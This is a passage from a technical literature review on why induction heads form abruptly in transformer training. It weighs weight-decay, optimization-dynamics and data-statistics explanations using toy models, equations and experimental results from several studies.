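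Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task contradicts the claim about regression as stated. It seems defensible to make the narrower claim that decay is needed if the first solution leaves no training error for the gradient to act on. In the polynomial task, the lazy fit was imperfect, so the gradient could go on to improve the features. Gning and Dohmatob's model is also consistent with the narrower claim. If the noise features outnumber the examples, they can fit every label exactly, and the model does not learn the real feature.

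This narrower claim gives little reason to expect that language models need weight decay. Their loss stays well above zero because text can't be predicted perfectly, and in single-epoch training the model makes new errors on each batch.

### What the view would predict for language models

Varma and colleagues apply circuit efficiency to induction heads only to suggest why in-context learning persists under weight decay and fades without it. They do not claim that it explains how induction heads form. They expect efficiency and learning speed to still matter in realistic models, but point out that such models contain many circuits with a wide range of both. Their account of a sharp switch requires two distinct groups of circuits with nothing in between, so extending it to the early transition in language models is an inference from their work.

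The natural alternative to an induction circuit in that extension is n-gram lookup, which predicts the next token from the last one or two using frequencies stored in the weights. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs. A model can skip the rare ones and compress the rest, but the weight norm it needs still grows with the number of patterns it stores. An induction circuit handles any repeated pattern with the same few heads, so it could well need less weight norm for each correct prediction.

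If weight decay drove the switch from lookup to induction, the transition should not happen at λ = 0, or should happen much later if implicit bias caused the same switch more slowly. At a fixed learning rate, it should happen sooner as λ rises. The induction circuit should grow unseen during the plateau, and lookup should weaken and the weights shrink during a clean-up phase.

There are reasons to doubt the extension even before testing these predictions on sequence models. The two circuits in modular addition fit the training data equally well, but induction can predict an unusual surname when it recurs and lookup cannot. Induction therefore lowers the training loss, and gradient descent strengthens it even without weight decay. Also, when a network groks, its training loss is already low and the sudden drop is in the test loss, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw the drop in the training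 loss.

The timing also fits the weight decay explanation badly. Nanda and colleagues' network took more than nine decay timescales to generalize. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, nine timescales would be 90,000 steps, but the small models of Olsson and colleagues formed induction heads within their first 5,000 steps. This mismatch is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't refute the explanation, because the number of timescales may differ between tasks.

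In an experiment close to the language-model case, Nanda and colleagues also trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to predict repeated sequences within random tokens. It grokked when trained on only 512 examples. When every step used new data, induction heads still formed abruptly, but training and test loss fell together, without grokking. Weight decay was on in both cases, so the experiment does not show that the transition can happen without it, only that an abrupt transition does not require a memorizing circuit to fit the training set first. Nanda and colleagues therefore treat grokking as a phase transition combined with limited data and regularization, and they suspect that the transition itself occurs because it is difficult to learn a circuit whose parts are useful only together.

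## The optimization view: the parts of a circuit must be learned together

Gradient descent alone can produce a plateau followed by a sudden drop in loss when a model's output depends on the product of two or more parts. The gradient for each part is then proportional to the product of the others, so while all the parts are close to zero, each gets almost no gradient and the loss barely changes. Once they have grown a little, each speeds up the growth of the rest. The two heads of an induction circuit seem to fit this description, since neither does much for induction without the other.

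### Products and saddle points

The theory goes back to deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in a row with no nonlinear step in between. Such a network can represent only what a single matrix could, but it learns differently, and Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli worked out its learning dynamics in 2013. The smallest version has one weight in each of two layers, a and b, so it multiplies its input by ab. Suppose the correct multiplier is 1 and the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps then gives

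da/dt = b(1 − ab)

db/dt = a(1 − ab)

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. At a = b = 0 both rates are zero, although the loss is not at a minimum. This is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

Starting closer to the saddle lengthens the plateau but does not slow the drop that follows. If both weights start at 0.01, their product takes about 3.5 time units to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If both start at 0.0001, the product takes 8.1 units to reach 0.1 and still takes 2.2 more to reach 0.9.

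A third factor makes the plateau far longer. When the output depends on abc, the gradient for each weight contains the product of the other two, which both start small. With all three weights starting at 0.01, abc needs about 99 time units to reach one half, compared with 4.6 for ab. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 still takes only about 2 time units. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* proves that, in a similar model made of three vectors, the point where all three are zero is a saddle, and that a step of size ε from it in a good direction lowers the loss by an amount of order ε³, compared with ε² for two vectors.

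### A plateau from two equations

In an induction circuit, both heads have sparse attention, meaning that they concentrate on one or a few tokens. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, designed a task in which they could calculate how long such attention takes to develop. The input is a sequence of T random vectors, x₁ to x_T, each with d components. The correct output is W\*x_T, where W\* is a fixed matrix. A model therefore has to learn both to read the last vector and to apply the right matrix to it. Their toy model computes

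y = W · (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α_T x_T)

The softmax function turns T adjustable scores, which can be any numbers, into attention weights α₁ to α_T that are positive and add up to 1. In a real attention head, the scores also depend on the tokens' content, but here they depend only on position.

Suppose that W starts at zero, that all scores start equal, and that training follows the average gradient over all possible data in very small steps. Two numbers then describe the whole of training. The first, w, measures how far W has moved towards W\*, and it equals √d in a perfect solution. The second, Δa, is the last token's score minus the score of any other token. The attention on the last token is

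α = 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−Δa))

which starts at 1/T. The two numbers change according to

dw/dt = α(√d − αw)/d − (1 − α)²w/(d(T − 1))

dΔa/dt = α(1 − α) · [w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1))]

In each equation, the first term is the signal from the last token and the second comes from the noise from the other tokens. At the start, w = 0 and α = 1/T, so w grows at a rate of only 1/(√d·T). Attention does not change, because attending to the correct token does not help while W is zero. The matrix W therefore has to improve a little before attention can.

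To estimate the length of the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues linearize the equations, which means keeping only the terms that matter while w and Δa are small. For large T and d this leaves

dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa)/(√d·T)

dΔa/dt ≈ w/(√d·T)

Each quantity now drives the other, as in the product ab, and both soon grow exponentially at the rate 1/(√d·T). The time until the loss has fallen by a fraction ε is

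t = (√d·T/2) · ln(ε√d·T)

With T = 512 and d = 64, √d·T is 4,096. For the loss to fall by 80% (ε = 0.8), the formula gives 2,048 × ln(3,277), or about 16,600 time units. The full derivation has an extra factor of 2 inside the logarithm, which raises the estimate to about 18,000.

Both estimates are too long. In simulations of the toy model, the plateau length closely followed 1.51·T^0.99·d^0.49, which gives about 5,600 time units here. Most of the gap comes from the linearization, which treats attention as growing in proportion to Δa, when it grows exponentially. With the exponential kept and the smaller terms dropped, the equations become

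dw/dt ≈ e^Δa/(√d·T)

dΔa/dt ≈ w·e^Δa/(√d·T)

and their solution leaves the plateau after about 1.25·√d·T, or 5,100 units. The linearized formula is thus a good guide to how the plateau scales with T and d, but a poor one to its absolute length.

None of these equations contains a weight-decay term, so the toy model goes through its transition at λ = 0. Adding decay under plain gradient descent would subtract λw from the first rate and λΔa from the second, which would slow the escape. In the worked example, the growth rate is 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so a decay coefficient of 0.001 would keep the toy model on its plateau indefinitely. That number does not carry over to AdamW, which rescales the gradients but not the decay. Still, if a transition can happen only after a product grows from near zero, stronger decay should delay it, unless decay also speeds up learning by raising the effective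 learning rate. The regularization view instead predicts that stronger decay makes the transition happen earlier.

### Real transformers and the effect of Adam

Zucchet and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on a more realistic version of the task, in which the relevant token appears at a random position and carries a marker. They list no weight decay among their training settings. The plateau and the sharp drop remained, but the exponents changed.

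| Model and optimizer | Fitted plateau length | Effect of doubling T | Effect of doubling d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, gradient descent | 1.51·T^0.99·d^0.49 | × 2.0 | × 1.4 |
| Transformer (2 layers, 4 heads), Adam | 0.76·T^0.80·d^1.29 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |
| Transformer (1 layer, 1 head), Adam | 1.45·T^0.57·d^1.31 | × 1.5 | × 2.5 |
| Transformer (1 layer, 1 head), SGD | 6.42·T^1.07·d^1.44 | × 2.1 | × 2.7 |

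On the hardest versions of the task, Adam left the plateau almost a hundred times sooner than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is the plain update without Adam's rescaling. This is likely because the rescaling keeps a weight moving at a reasonable speed even when its gradients are tiny. The optimizer therefore strongly influenced when the transition happened in these experiments.

Repetition also shortens the wait. If the relevant token appears B times in the sequence, T/B replaces T in the toy model's law, because uniform attention already gives the token B times as much weight. Repeating one token across many training examples also helps. The matrix W learns that token's direction first, which gives attention an early signal, and better attention then speeds up the learning of every other direction.

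The toy task requires sparse attention by design, so Zucchet and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on associative recall, where a model reads a list of key–value pairs and must then give the value paired with a repeated key. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. Both of the circuit's attention patterns sharpened together in one sudden transition. The time to reach 5% accuracy grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79 and the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the number of pairs multiplied the time by 4.8. Zucchet and colleagues suspect the second exponent is so high because two sparse patterns have to develop jointly and each adds its own dependence on length. Repetition within a sequence made the transition up to four times faster, but too much repetition led to shortcuts, such as picking the most frequent value, that failed on sequences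 without repeats.

### Attention improves before the loss falls

If the loss drops only once attention has improved enough, attention should measurably improve before the drop, and helping or hindering it should change when the drop happens. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) tested both predictions. In the paper's main task, a transformer reads 16 numbers and outputs 16 more. The first output copies the first input, and each later one is the sum of two neighbouring inputs modulo 17. For inputs that begin 5, 14, 9, the outputs begin 5, 2, 6.

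A transformer with one layer and one head still went through a plateau and then a sudden drop in loss when trained using Adam, with no weight decay and 256 new sequences at every step.

During the plateau, the model got the easy first output right and mostly repeated itself on the rest. By about step 50, roughly 80% of its outputs were the same as the next one. The internal vectors at different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Meanwhile, attention was already improving. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to the inputs each output depends on. That share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, and it increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely falling.

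To see whether attention controlled the timing, they multiplied the model's attention to the correct inputs by a constant during training. A constant of 10 made the drop happen earlier and reduced the repetition, while constants of 0.5 and 0.2 delayed the drop and prolonged the repetition. They also copied the attention and embedding weights from a trained model, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from scratch, which eliminated the plateau. Freezing trained MLP weights instead, or trained embeddings and output weights, left a long plateau.

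Plateaus also appeared with SGD and with standard softmax attention. The main experiments used linear attention, which omits the softmax, because earlier work had attributed small gradients to the softmax. The plateau still occurred, so the softmax cannot be its only cause. Gopalani and Hu leave open why attention develops slowly. The product account is one possible explanation, but they did not test it.

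The collapse seen in the small models also appears early in the pretraining of real language models. In four Pythia models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors was 0.4–0.65 at the start of training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many of the outputs repeated a single token, such as a line break. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the similarity was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. However, these measurements do not track any attention head, so they cannot show that slow learning of attention caused the collapse or that a circuit formed as it ended.

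### From toy products to the induction circuit

The remaining studies apply this reasoning to the induction circuit. In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained a network with two attention layers and a classifier on top. The input consists of item–label pairs followed by one more item, whose label the network must predict. When the items are new and their labels are random, the network can find the answer only in the context. Reddy used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 and mentions no weight decay.

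Accuracy rose slowly at first and then jumped. In the slow phase, the network learned to guess one of the labels in the context. With 32 possible labels and eight in the context, this raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Attention to the previous token and attention to the correct label both appeared only at the jump.

Reddy reproduces this behaviour with a model of three numbers. Here p is the strength of previous-token attention in the first layer, m the strength of matching in the second, and c how strongly the classifier turns a label it receives into a prediction of that label. With N pairs in the context and M possible labels, the loss is

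loss = log(1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (M − N)e^(−z′))

z = c·(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N)

z′ = c·e^y/(e^y + 2N)

y = m·e^p/(e^p + N)

z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over labels absent from the context. Of the three numbers, p acts only through m, and m only through c. When all three are zero, m and p get no gradient, but the loss falls with c at a rate of (M − N)/(M(2N + 1)), which is about 0.044 for N = 8 and M = 32. In the slow phase, c grows and shifts probability away from the absent labels. A larger c also gives m a gradient, a larger m gives p a gradient, and the loss then drops quickly.

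This explanation can be tested by having every possible label appear in the context (M = N). Guessing a label from the context then gives no advantage, so c also loses its initial gradient and the starting point becomes a saddle. With eight labels and eight pairs, only two of six runs formed the circuit, and the other four slowly settled on a worse solution. The full two-layer network was also unreliable in this setting. Whether gradient descent finds the circuit can therefore depend on learning an easier skill first. Reddy calls this an intrinsic curriculum.

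The most direct experimental evidence that interacting parts cause the jump comes from *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, where Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues fixed parts of the circuit in place during training. In their task, the context contains two handwritten characters, each paired with one of five labels, and then a third character that matches one of the two. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers using Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.00001. They list no weight decay and say they used no regularization such as dropout. The training set had 78,400 sequences, so a standard run of a million sequences repeated each one about 13 times. The network could have memorized them, but after training it also handled characters and label pairs it had never seen.

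Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping, which from the first training step replaces chosen activations with the ones a perfect circuit would produce. The other parts then learn as if the clamped part were already finished. If the sudden drop in loss occurs because several parts depend on one another to learn, it should disappear when only one part is left to learn. They applied the clamps to a network in which a single second-layer head was active.

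Fixing only the first layer's previous-token attention changed little. When they also fixed what that layer copied forward, the transition shortened from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000, though a plateau remained. When they fixed the whole matching operation, so that the network had only to learn to copy a label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Fixing the copying left a short plateau and a quick drop, and fixing the first layer as well made the curve nearly smooth again. They conclude that three parts interact:

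- attending to the previous token and copying its identity forward
- matching the current token to that copied identity
- copying the matched label to the output

Many earlier studies had treated the last of these as easy. The clamps also explained changes in timing. More kinds of character delayed the transition by slowing the matching part, and more labels delayed it by slowing the copying part.

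Measuring each part in an ordinary run would have missed this structure, because there all the parts appear to jump at once. However, the clamp on the first layer also kept its output separate from the original input, which made the second layer's job somewhat easier, so a finished first layer only partly explains the shorter transition. The result also covers only one small circuit on one task.

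In the same study, Singh and colleagues froze a first layer taken from a trained network and found that the second layer learned much faster if its initial weights came from the same random start. A trained layer adds its output to the running vector along particular directions, and layers from a different start have to be trained to use those directions. A similar mismatch may explain why frozen MLP weights did not shorten a plateau in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, since the new attention layer has to be trained to produce output in the directions the MLP uses as input. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the MLP is unimportant.

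In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), the three-number description follows from the training of the weights themselves. Muşat and colleagues first trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer on lists of eight item–label pairs, with new sequences at every step. An induction circuit formed within 300 steps. This run did use weight decay (η = 0.001, λ = 0.01), but the decay timescale was 100,000 steps, so decay alone would have shrunk a weight by about 0.3% in 300 steps.

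For their theory, Muşat and colleagues used a simplified transformer that stores each layer's output beside its input instead of adding the two. With vectors of length 32, it has 28,672 weights. They proved that these weights can change in only 19 independent ways if all the weights start at zero, training follows the average gradient over all the data, and the data favour no particular direction. In experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and these correspond to p, m and c in Reddy's model. When they trained only those three and held the other 16 at zero, the transition looked almost the same and came slightly sooner.

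Early in training, and for a large number of pairs N, their equations are approximately

dc/dt ≈ (1 − c)/N

dm/dt ≈ c·e^p/(2N²)

dp/dt ≈ m·c·e^p/(2N²)

The output part c can grow first because untrained attention already returns an average of the whole context, which includes the right label. Matching (m) gets a gradient only once c has grown, and previous-token attention (p) gets one only once both c and m have grown. Once c is close to 1, the equations for m and p have the same form as those for w and Δa in the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, with 2N² in place of √d·T, so the same feedback produces the plateau in both models.

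Muşat and colleagues prove that c always emerges first, then m, then p, and that the total time grows as N². Doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple this time, which is close to the factor of 4.8 measured in the four-layer transformers on associative recall. The agreement is encouraging because those transformers used Adam and ordinary random starting weights. The proof assumes plain gradient descent without weight decay, orthogonal inputs, and a question that always concerns the last pair.

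### The objection from designed tasks

These are all small tasks designed so that, past a certain point, learning the circuit under study is the only good way to lower the loss. A language model trained on ordinary text always has something else to learn, and its loss keeps falling before induction heads form. Olsson and colleagues saw a small bump in the loss curve rather than a long plateau followed by a sharp drop. This is consistent with the optimization view if the plateau occurs only in the part of the loss that depends on induction and steady gains elsewhere hide it.

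A harder problem is that the parts of an induction circuit may be useful separately in real text. A previous-token head lets a model predict from the last two tokens instead of one, so it could develop before any induction head exists. Toy models that treat the circuit as a product of parts that all start near zero would then describe real training poorly, and the wait before the circuit forms would be shorter than they suggest. Reddy's intrinsic curriculum allows for this, because learning an easier skill first prepares one part of the circuit. But a theory that allows both long and short waits can't predict much without measurements from real training.

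Singh and colleagues say they used small models because academic computing resources are limited and small models can be understood more deeply. They also point out that the original work on induction circuits relied on small models. Zucchet and colleagues can cite associative recall, a task that doesn't force the model to use sparse attention. They concede that simple networks without attention also learn abruptly, so sparse attention can't be the whole explanation. They add that most reports of sudden new abilities in large models vary model size and training length together, so it is unclear whether longer training is responsible. Reddy accepts that larger models may use different mechanisms, and notes that language models often use the same weights to read and predict tokens, which might give c a head start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

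Models also learn in stages on designed tasks with other structures. *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) describes a small transformer trained to predict how potions change stones in a game, and matches each rise in accuracy to a separate skill. The model first learned to restrict its answers to the eight stones in the prompt, and only later to identify the right one. But it was trained with dropout, for up to 1,000 epochs on a fixed training set, so the result does not show that such stages occur without explicit regularization.

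The smeared-key experiment of Olsson and colleagues is the closest counterpart to clamping on natural text. Their two-layer models went through the transition earlier, as the product account predicts if training no longer has to learn one of the factors. The transition would also be expected to come earlier if the circuit were simply easier to build, so the result supports the product account but doesn't distinguish it from that explanation.

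The toy models also don't predict when induction heads should form in a language model. In Zucchet and colleagues' transformers, the exponent relating the wait to sequence length ranged from about 0.3, when the relevant token stayed in one position, to 1.07 with SGD. If sequences were ten times longer, an exponent of 0.3 would double the wait, while 1.07 would make it almost twelve times as long.

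## The data view: statistics of the text decide whether and when a circuit forms

A copying circuit is useful only if passages repeat themselves in ways that a model could not have learned from other text. On the data view, an induction head forms when copying helps predict the text often enough, and the same statistics influence how soon it forms. Work on training data has also produced a formula for when induction heads form in language models, at least within a certain range of settings, which the toy models of the optimization view have not.

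The idea comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022). They trained transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters followed by one more character to classify. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorize the label. In "bursty" sequences, the final character also appeared three times in the context, so a model could look up its label there instead. To test for lookup alone, they used new characters with randomly assigned labels.

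Models trained on a larger share of bursty sequences became better at lookup and worse at recalling labels from their weights. Using 1,600 kinds of character instead of 100, which made each kind rarer, had the same effect. Models learned to do both only when a few kinds were common and most were rare, as with words in natural language. Recurrent networks of the same size never learned lookup from the same data, so the data alone were not sufficient. Chan and colleagues measured accuracy, not attention heads, and did not determine what in ordinary text would produce an induction head.

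### A formula for the emergence point

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) took up that question in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text, in a single pass, and measured the highest prefix-matching score of any head at 30 checkpoints. They fitted three connected straight segments to each curve, for the flat start, the steep rise and the final plateau. The emergence point is where the flat start meets the rise, and the slope of the middle segment shows how fast the head then strengthens.

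They varied the batch size B, which is the number of sequences per update, and the context size C, which is the number of tokens per sequence. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. In the others, the number of updates before the emergence point was approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

The six Pythia models in the study had B = 1,024 and C = 2,048. The numerator is about 574,000, B^0.37 is about 13 and C^0.62 is about 113, so U is about 390 updates. Each update processes 2.1 million tokens, so the emergence point is at about 0.8 billion tokens.

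Both exponents would be 0 if only the number of updates mattered, and 1 if only the number of tokens mattered. The fitted values lie in between. Doubling the batch size reduces the updates needed by 23% but raises the tokens needed by 55%, probably because a larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, but not proportionally better.

The fit covers 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no detectable effect on how many updates it took for induction heads to form. Given the uncertainty in the fit, a tenfold larger model could need anywhere from 26% fewer updates to 33% more. All the models above 350 million parameters also shared one batch size and one context size.

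Predicted and observed token counts correlate at r = .986, but this overstates the formula's accuracy. Both counts include the factor B · C, so they would correlate fairly well even if the formula predicted updates badly. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the number of updates on four fifths of the models and predicted the rest, the formula explained 77–93% of the variation. They also repeated six settings with three random seeds each, and the table compares the averages with the formula's predictions.

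| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the formula | Updates measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula captures the broad trend, but the gains from longer contexts level off. It predicts that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens of context should reduce the number of updates by 35%, but the actual reduction was about 11%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that very long contexts may even delay induction heads, because the earlier copy of a token becomes harder to find among so many others. This would agree with the associative-recall experiments of Zucchet and colleagues, in which longer lists caused a longer delay.

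The formula also predicts poorly for the small models of Olsson and colleagues. It gives roughly 360 updates for their settings, but their transition took place between about steps 1,000 and 3,000. Their long learning-rate warm-up may explain part of the gap, though using the formula far outside the settings that produced it would be unwise.

The timing formula may not be a law about data. Batch size is not a property of the text, and context size is only partly one, because longer passages contain more repeats but also put more tokens into each update. To separate these effects, Aoyama and colleagues kept both sizes fixed and selected passages to vary the share that contained a repeated word pair. When only 30% of passages contained one, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition made the heads strengthen faster but did not significantly change when they emerged. Repetition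 here influenced whether the heads formed and how strong they became, but the timing formula fits the optimization view at least as well as the data view. The formula could not include weight decay, because every model they trained used the same value, 0.1.

### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

The share of passages with a repeat is a crude measure, so Aoyama and colleagues defined two finer ones. Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability, P_B, is the share of those repeated tokens whose next token is the same as before. Take the ten-token sequence

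A B C D E F A B E F

The last four tokens have all occurred before, so the frequency is 4/10. The second A is again followed by B, and the second E by F. The second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. An induction head would have predicted correctly in two of its four opportunities, so the reliability is 2/4.

They then trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. They generated the text from the word-pair statistics of real web text and adjusted the second half of each 64-token sequence to have the required values. Induction heads formed in one region of the grid and not in the other. In their fitted model, the best head reaches half the maximum score where

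P_B = 0.156 · P_A^(−0.378)

If a tenth of tokens are repeats, P_A^(−0.378) is about 2.39, so the next token must also repeat about 37% of the time. If half of tokens are repeats, 20% is enough. The line marks where heads reach half strength, and weaker ones form a little below it. For example, at a frequency of 0.1, a reliability of 0.3 produced induction heads.

Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, but only the first produced induction heads. This makes sense because the circuit copies, and more chances to copy hardly help if nine out of ten copies are wrong.

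The boundary should not be applied directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, 64-token passages have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07, while the boundary at that frequency is 0.30. At 2,048 tokens, the reliability is 0.17 and the boundary is 0.20. Models trained on this text formed induction heads at both lengths, even though reliability was below the boundary. A likely reason is that the averages obscure how unevenly words repeat in natural text, where names and technical terms repeat reliably but function words do not. In the generated text, every word had the same repetition rate, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that is a sensible way to imitate language.

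In a last experiment, they built text from scratch to see which other properties matter. They compared uniform, bell-shaped and Zipfian word frequencies (Zipfian text has a few very common words and many rare ones). They also varied whether each word influences the next, which they call local dependency, and whether words fall into categories whose members behave alike.

When the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs were both 0.1, no kind of text produced induction heads. When both were 0.9, every kind with local dependency did. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only text with local dependency, categories and Zipfian word frequencies produced them. No single property was sufficient, and local dependency was necessary as measured by the prefix-matching score.

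The last conclusion depends on which measure is used. Some heads still raised the probability of the correct token in text with very frequent repetition but no local dependency, even though they attended little to the expected position. That text was not truly free of dependency, because forcing pairs to repeat also makes each word depend on earlier ones. Aoyama and colleagues cannot explain the mismatch between the measures and suggest that these heads may copy by another mechanism.

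### Simpler statistics can get in the way

Several strategies usually help a model predict text, and some are easier to learn than copying. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues studied this in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), using sequences built from two or three distinct symbols. For each sequence, they drew a new random table of transition probabilities, which give the probability of each possible next symbol given the current one. Memorizing one table doesn't help with the next sequence, so a model has to estimate the probabilities from the context.

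The best simple strategy counts pairs. Suppose there are k symbols, and the current symbol i has occurred N_i times before, with j coming next on c_ij of those occasions. The estimated probability of j is then

(c_ij + 1)/(N_i + k)

With three symbols, if i has occurred ten times and j has followed it six times, the estimated probability that j comes next is 7/13, or about 54%. A two-layer transformer can compute this estimate with a generalized induction head, which attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

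Small two-layer transformers reached this solution in three stages. They first gave every symbol the same probability, then predicted each symbol according to how common it was in the context. The loss stayed near the level of that second strategy for a long time before the models switched quickly to counting pairs. One-layer transformers never made the switch. When the next symbol depended on the previous two, a larger model went through four stages, the last of which was counting triples.

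To find out whether the middle stage helps, Edelman and colleagues trained some models on tables that carry no useful single-symbol signal. These models learned to count pairs much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. The full paper concludes that the simpler solution may delay the final one, while a workshop abstract of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* states that it does.

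A simplified model suggests that the delay arises because the first layer gets a useful gradient only after the second layer has improved. At the start of training, the gradient correctly pushes the second layer towards matching symbols, but it pushes the first layer towards attending to the current token, when the pair-counting circuit needs the previous one. Counting single symbols requires attention to the current token, so the model settles on that strategy. The plateau therefore comes from the interaction between the layers, as the optimization view describes, but the statistics of the data affect how long it lasts.

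This seems to conflict with Reddy's intrinsic curriculum, but both could be right. In Reddy's account, the easier skill strengthens the output part, which the final circuit also uses, while here it trains the first layer to attend to the wrong place. An easy statistic in the text could speed up or slow down a circuit's formation, depending on which weights it trains.

Edelman and colleagues also prove that two gradient steps can take the simplified model to the pair-counting solution. The proof uses weight decay in the second layer and switches to harder sequences after the first step, but it does not show that weight decay is necessary.

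### Removing and repeating examples in real pretraining

Results from generated sequences might not carry over to real text, so it matters that Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) changed real training data in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. They estimated how much each training sequence contributed to an induction head in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Their method compares the gradient of the loss on the sequence with the gradient of a measure of how well the head works, correcting for the curvature of the loss. A sequence gets a high score if learning from it would strengthen the head.

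They then repeated the relevant part of training with the original settings, data order and random seeds, but removed or duplicated the highest-scoring sequences, up to 10% of the total. Removing them delayed or weakened the rise of the induction heads, and duplicating them made it happen earlier. Doing the same to random sequences had almost no effect. Weight decay and the optimizer did not change, so the shift in the transition was due to the data alone.

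Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML, database records and repeated strings of meaningless characters. This is consistent with the grid of 60 models, where reliable repetition was also important. Artificial text that imitated these patterns also raised induction scores. The version that Chen and colleagues based on examples from the smallest model had raised scores in the four models by about 10–16% at the end of the training window.

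The in-context learning score rose and fell with the induction heads. This adds evidence about training, whereas the ablations of larger models covered only finished networks. The evidence is not conclusive, because repetitive text could also improve in-context learning in other ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be hidden common causes.

The models ended up with similar induction scores with or without the extra examples. The influential sequences helped but were not required, and ordinary text seems to contain enough of a weaker training signal to produce the same heads a little later. The score continued to rise even when Chen and colleagues ignored 95% of sequences in the critical period.

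### How much data a specialized head needs

Training time and the amount of data seen normally grow together, so it is hard to tell which one a transition depends on. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) separated them by training many models on fixed datasets of different sizes. Each model was a small version of BERT, which fills in missing words, and the datasets ranged from 1,000 to 60,000 sequences of 128 tokens.

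Some heads in BERT learn to follow grammar, for example by attending from a noun to its verb. Catteau and colleagues measured how often the best head attended most strongly to the correct word. This rate rose sharply over a range of dataset sizes. Models trained on too few sequences overfitted before any such head appeared, and the rate rose suddenly during training only with larger datasets.

They explain the threshold with a solvable model in which attention has to find the one informative token among noise. Let m measure how far a head has aligned with the feature that marks this token, and let α be the number of training sequences divided by the length of each token's vector. They add a penalty of strength λ on squared weights. When the penalty is strong and m is close to zero, the training objective changes by about

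½(λ − αC)m²

Here C measures how quickly the average loss over all possible data falls as the head aligns with the feature. While α is below λ/C, the expression is positive and the best head does not align with the feature. As data is steadily added, the expression turns negative once α passes λ/C, and the best head abruptly begins to align. With λ = 3 and C = 0.5, this threshold is six sequences per dimension.

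The same C determines the timing when every example is new and there is no penalty at all. The alignment then starts at a tiny value of order η/√D, where η is the scale of the initial weights and D is the length of the token vectors, and grows as e^(Cτ), where τ is training time. It becomes visible after a time of about

τ ≈ (1/C) · log(√D/η)

A feature with twice the C takes half the data and half the time to learn. The model therefore learns the features of the text one after another, strongest first.

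This model does not support the simple explanation that regularization produces the circuit. In the version with new data at every step, the transition needs no penalty. In the strong-penalty limit, a larger λ raises the threshold, so the head needs more data. With a very weak penalty, two heads can first diverge by fitting noise, which also delays useful specialization.

The BERT experiments resemble language-model pretraining less than the theory suggests. They used weight decay and dropout, and trained for about 43 epochs even on the largest dataset. Catteau and colleagues also note that a true phase transition occurs only in the limit of infinite size, and that other sudden changes could come purely from the training dynamics.

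### Hidden structure as a common cause

In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) look for a deeper cause than repeated pairs, which are a surface property of text. Text about one subject has a hidden overall topic, each paragraph has its own narrower topic, and both influence the words. To predict well, a model has to combine clues about the overall topic from separate parts of the text.

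They argue that this kind of hierarchy explains induction heads, function vectors and the Hydra effect, in which later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part is removed. In a controlled test, they trained small transformers on two kinds of sequence with similar surface statistics. In one, a hidden variable linked all the segments, and in the other each segment stood alone. All three phenomena developed much more strongly with the hidden variable, although the difference in the Hydra effect was clear only when they removed single heads rather than whole layers.

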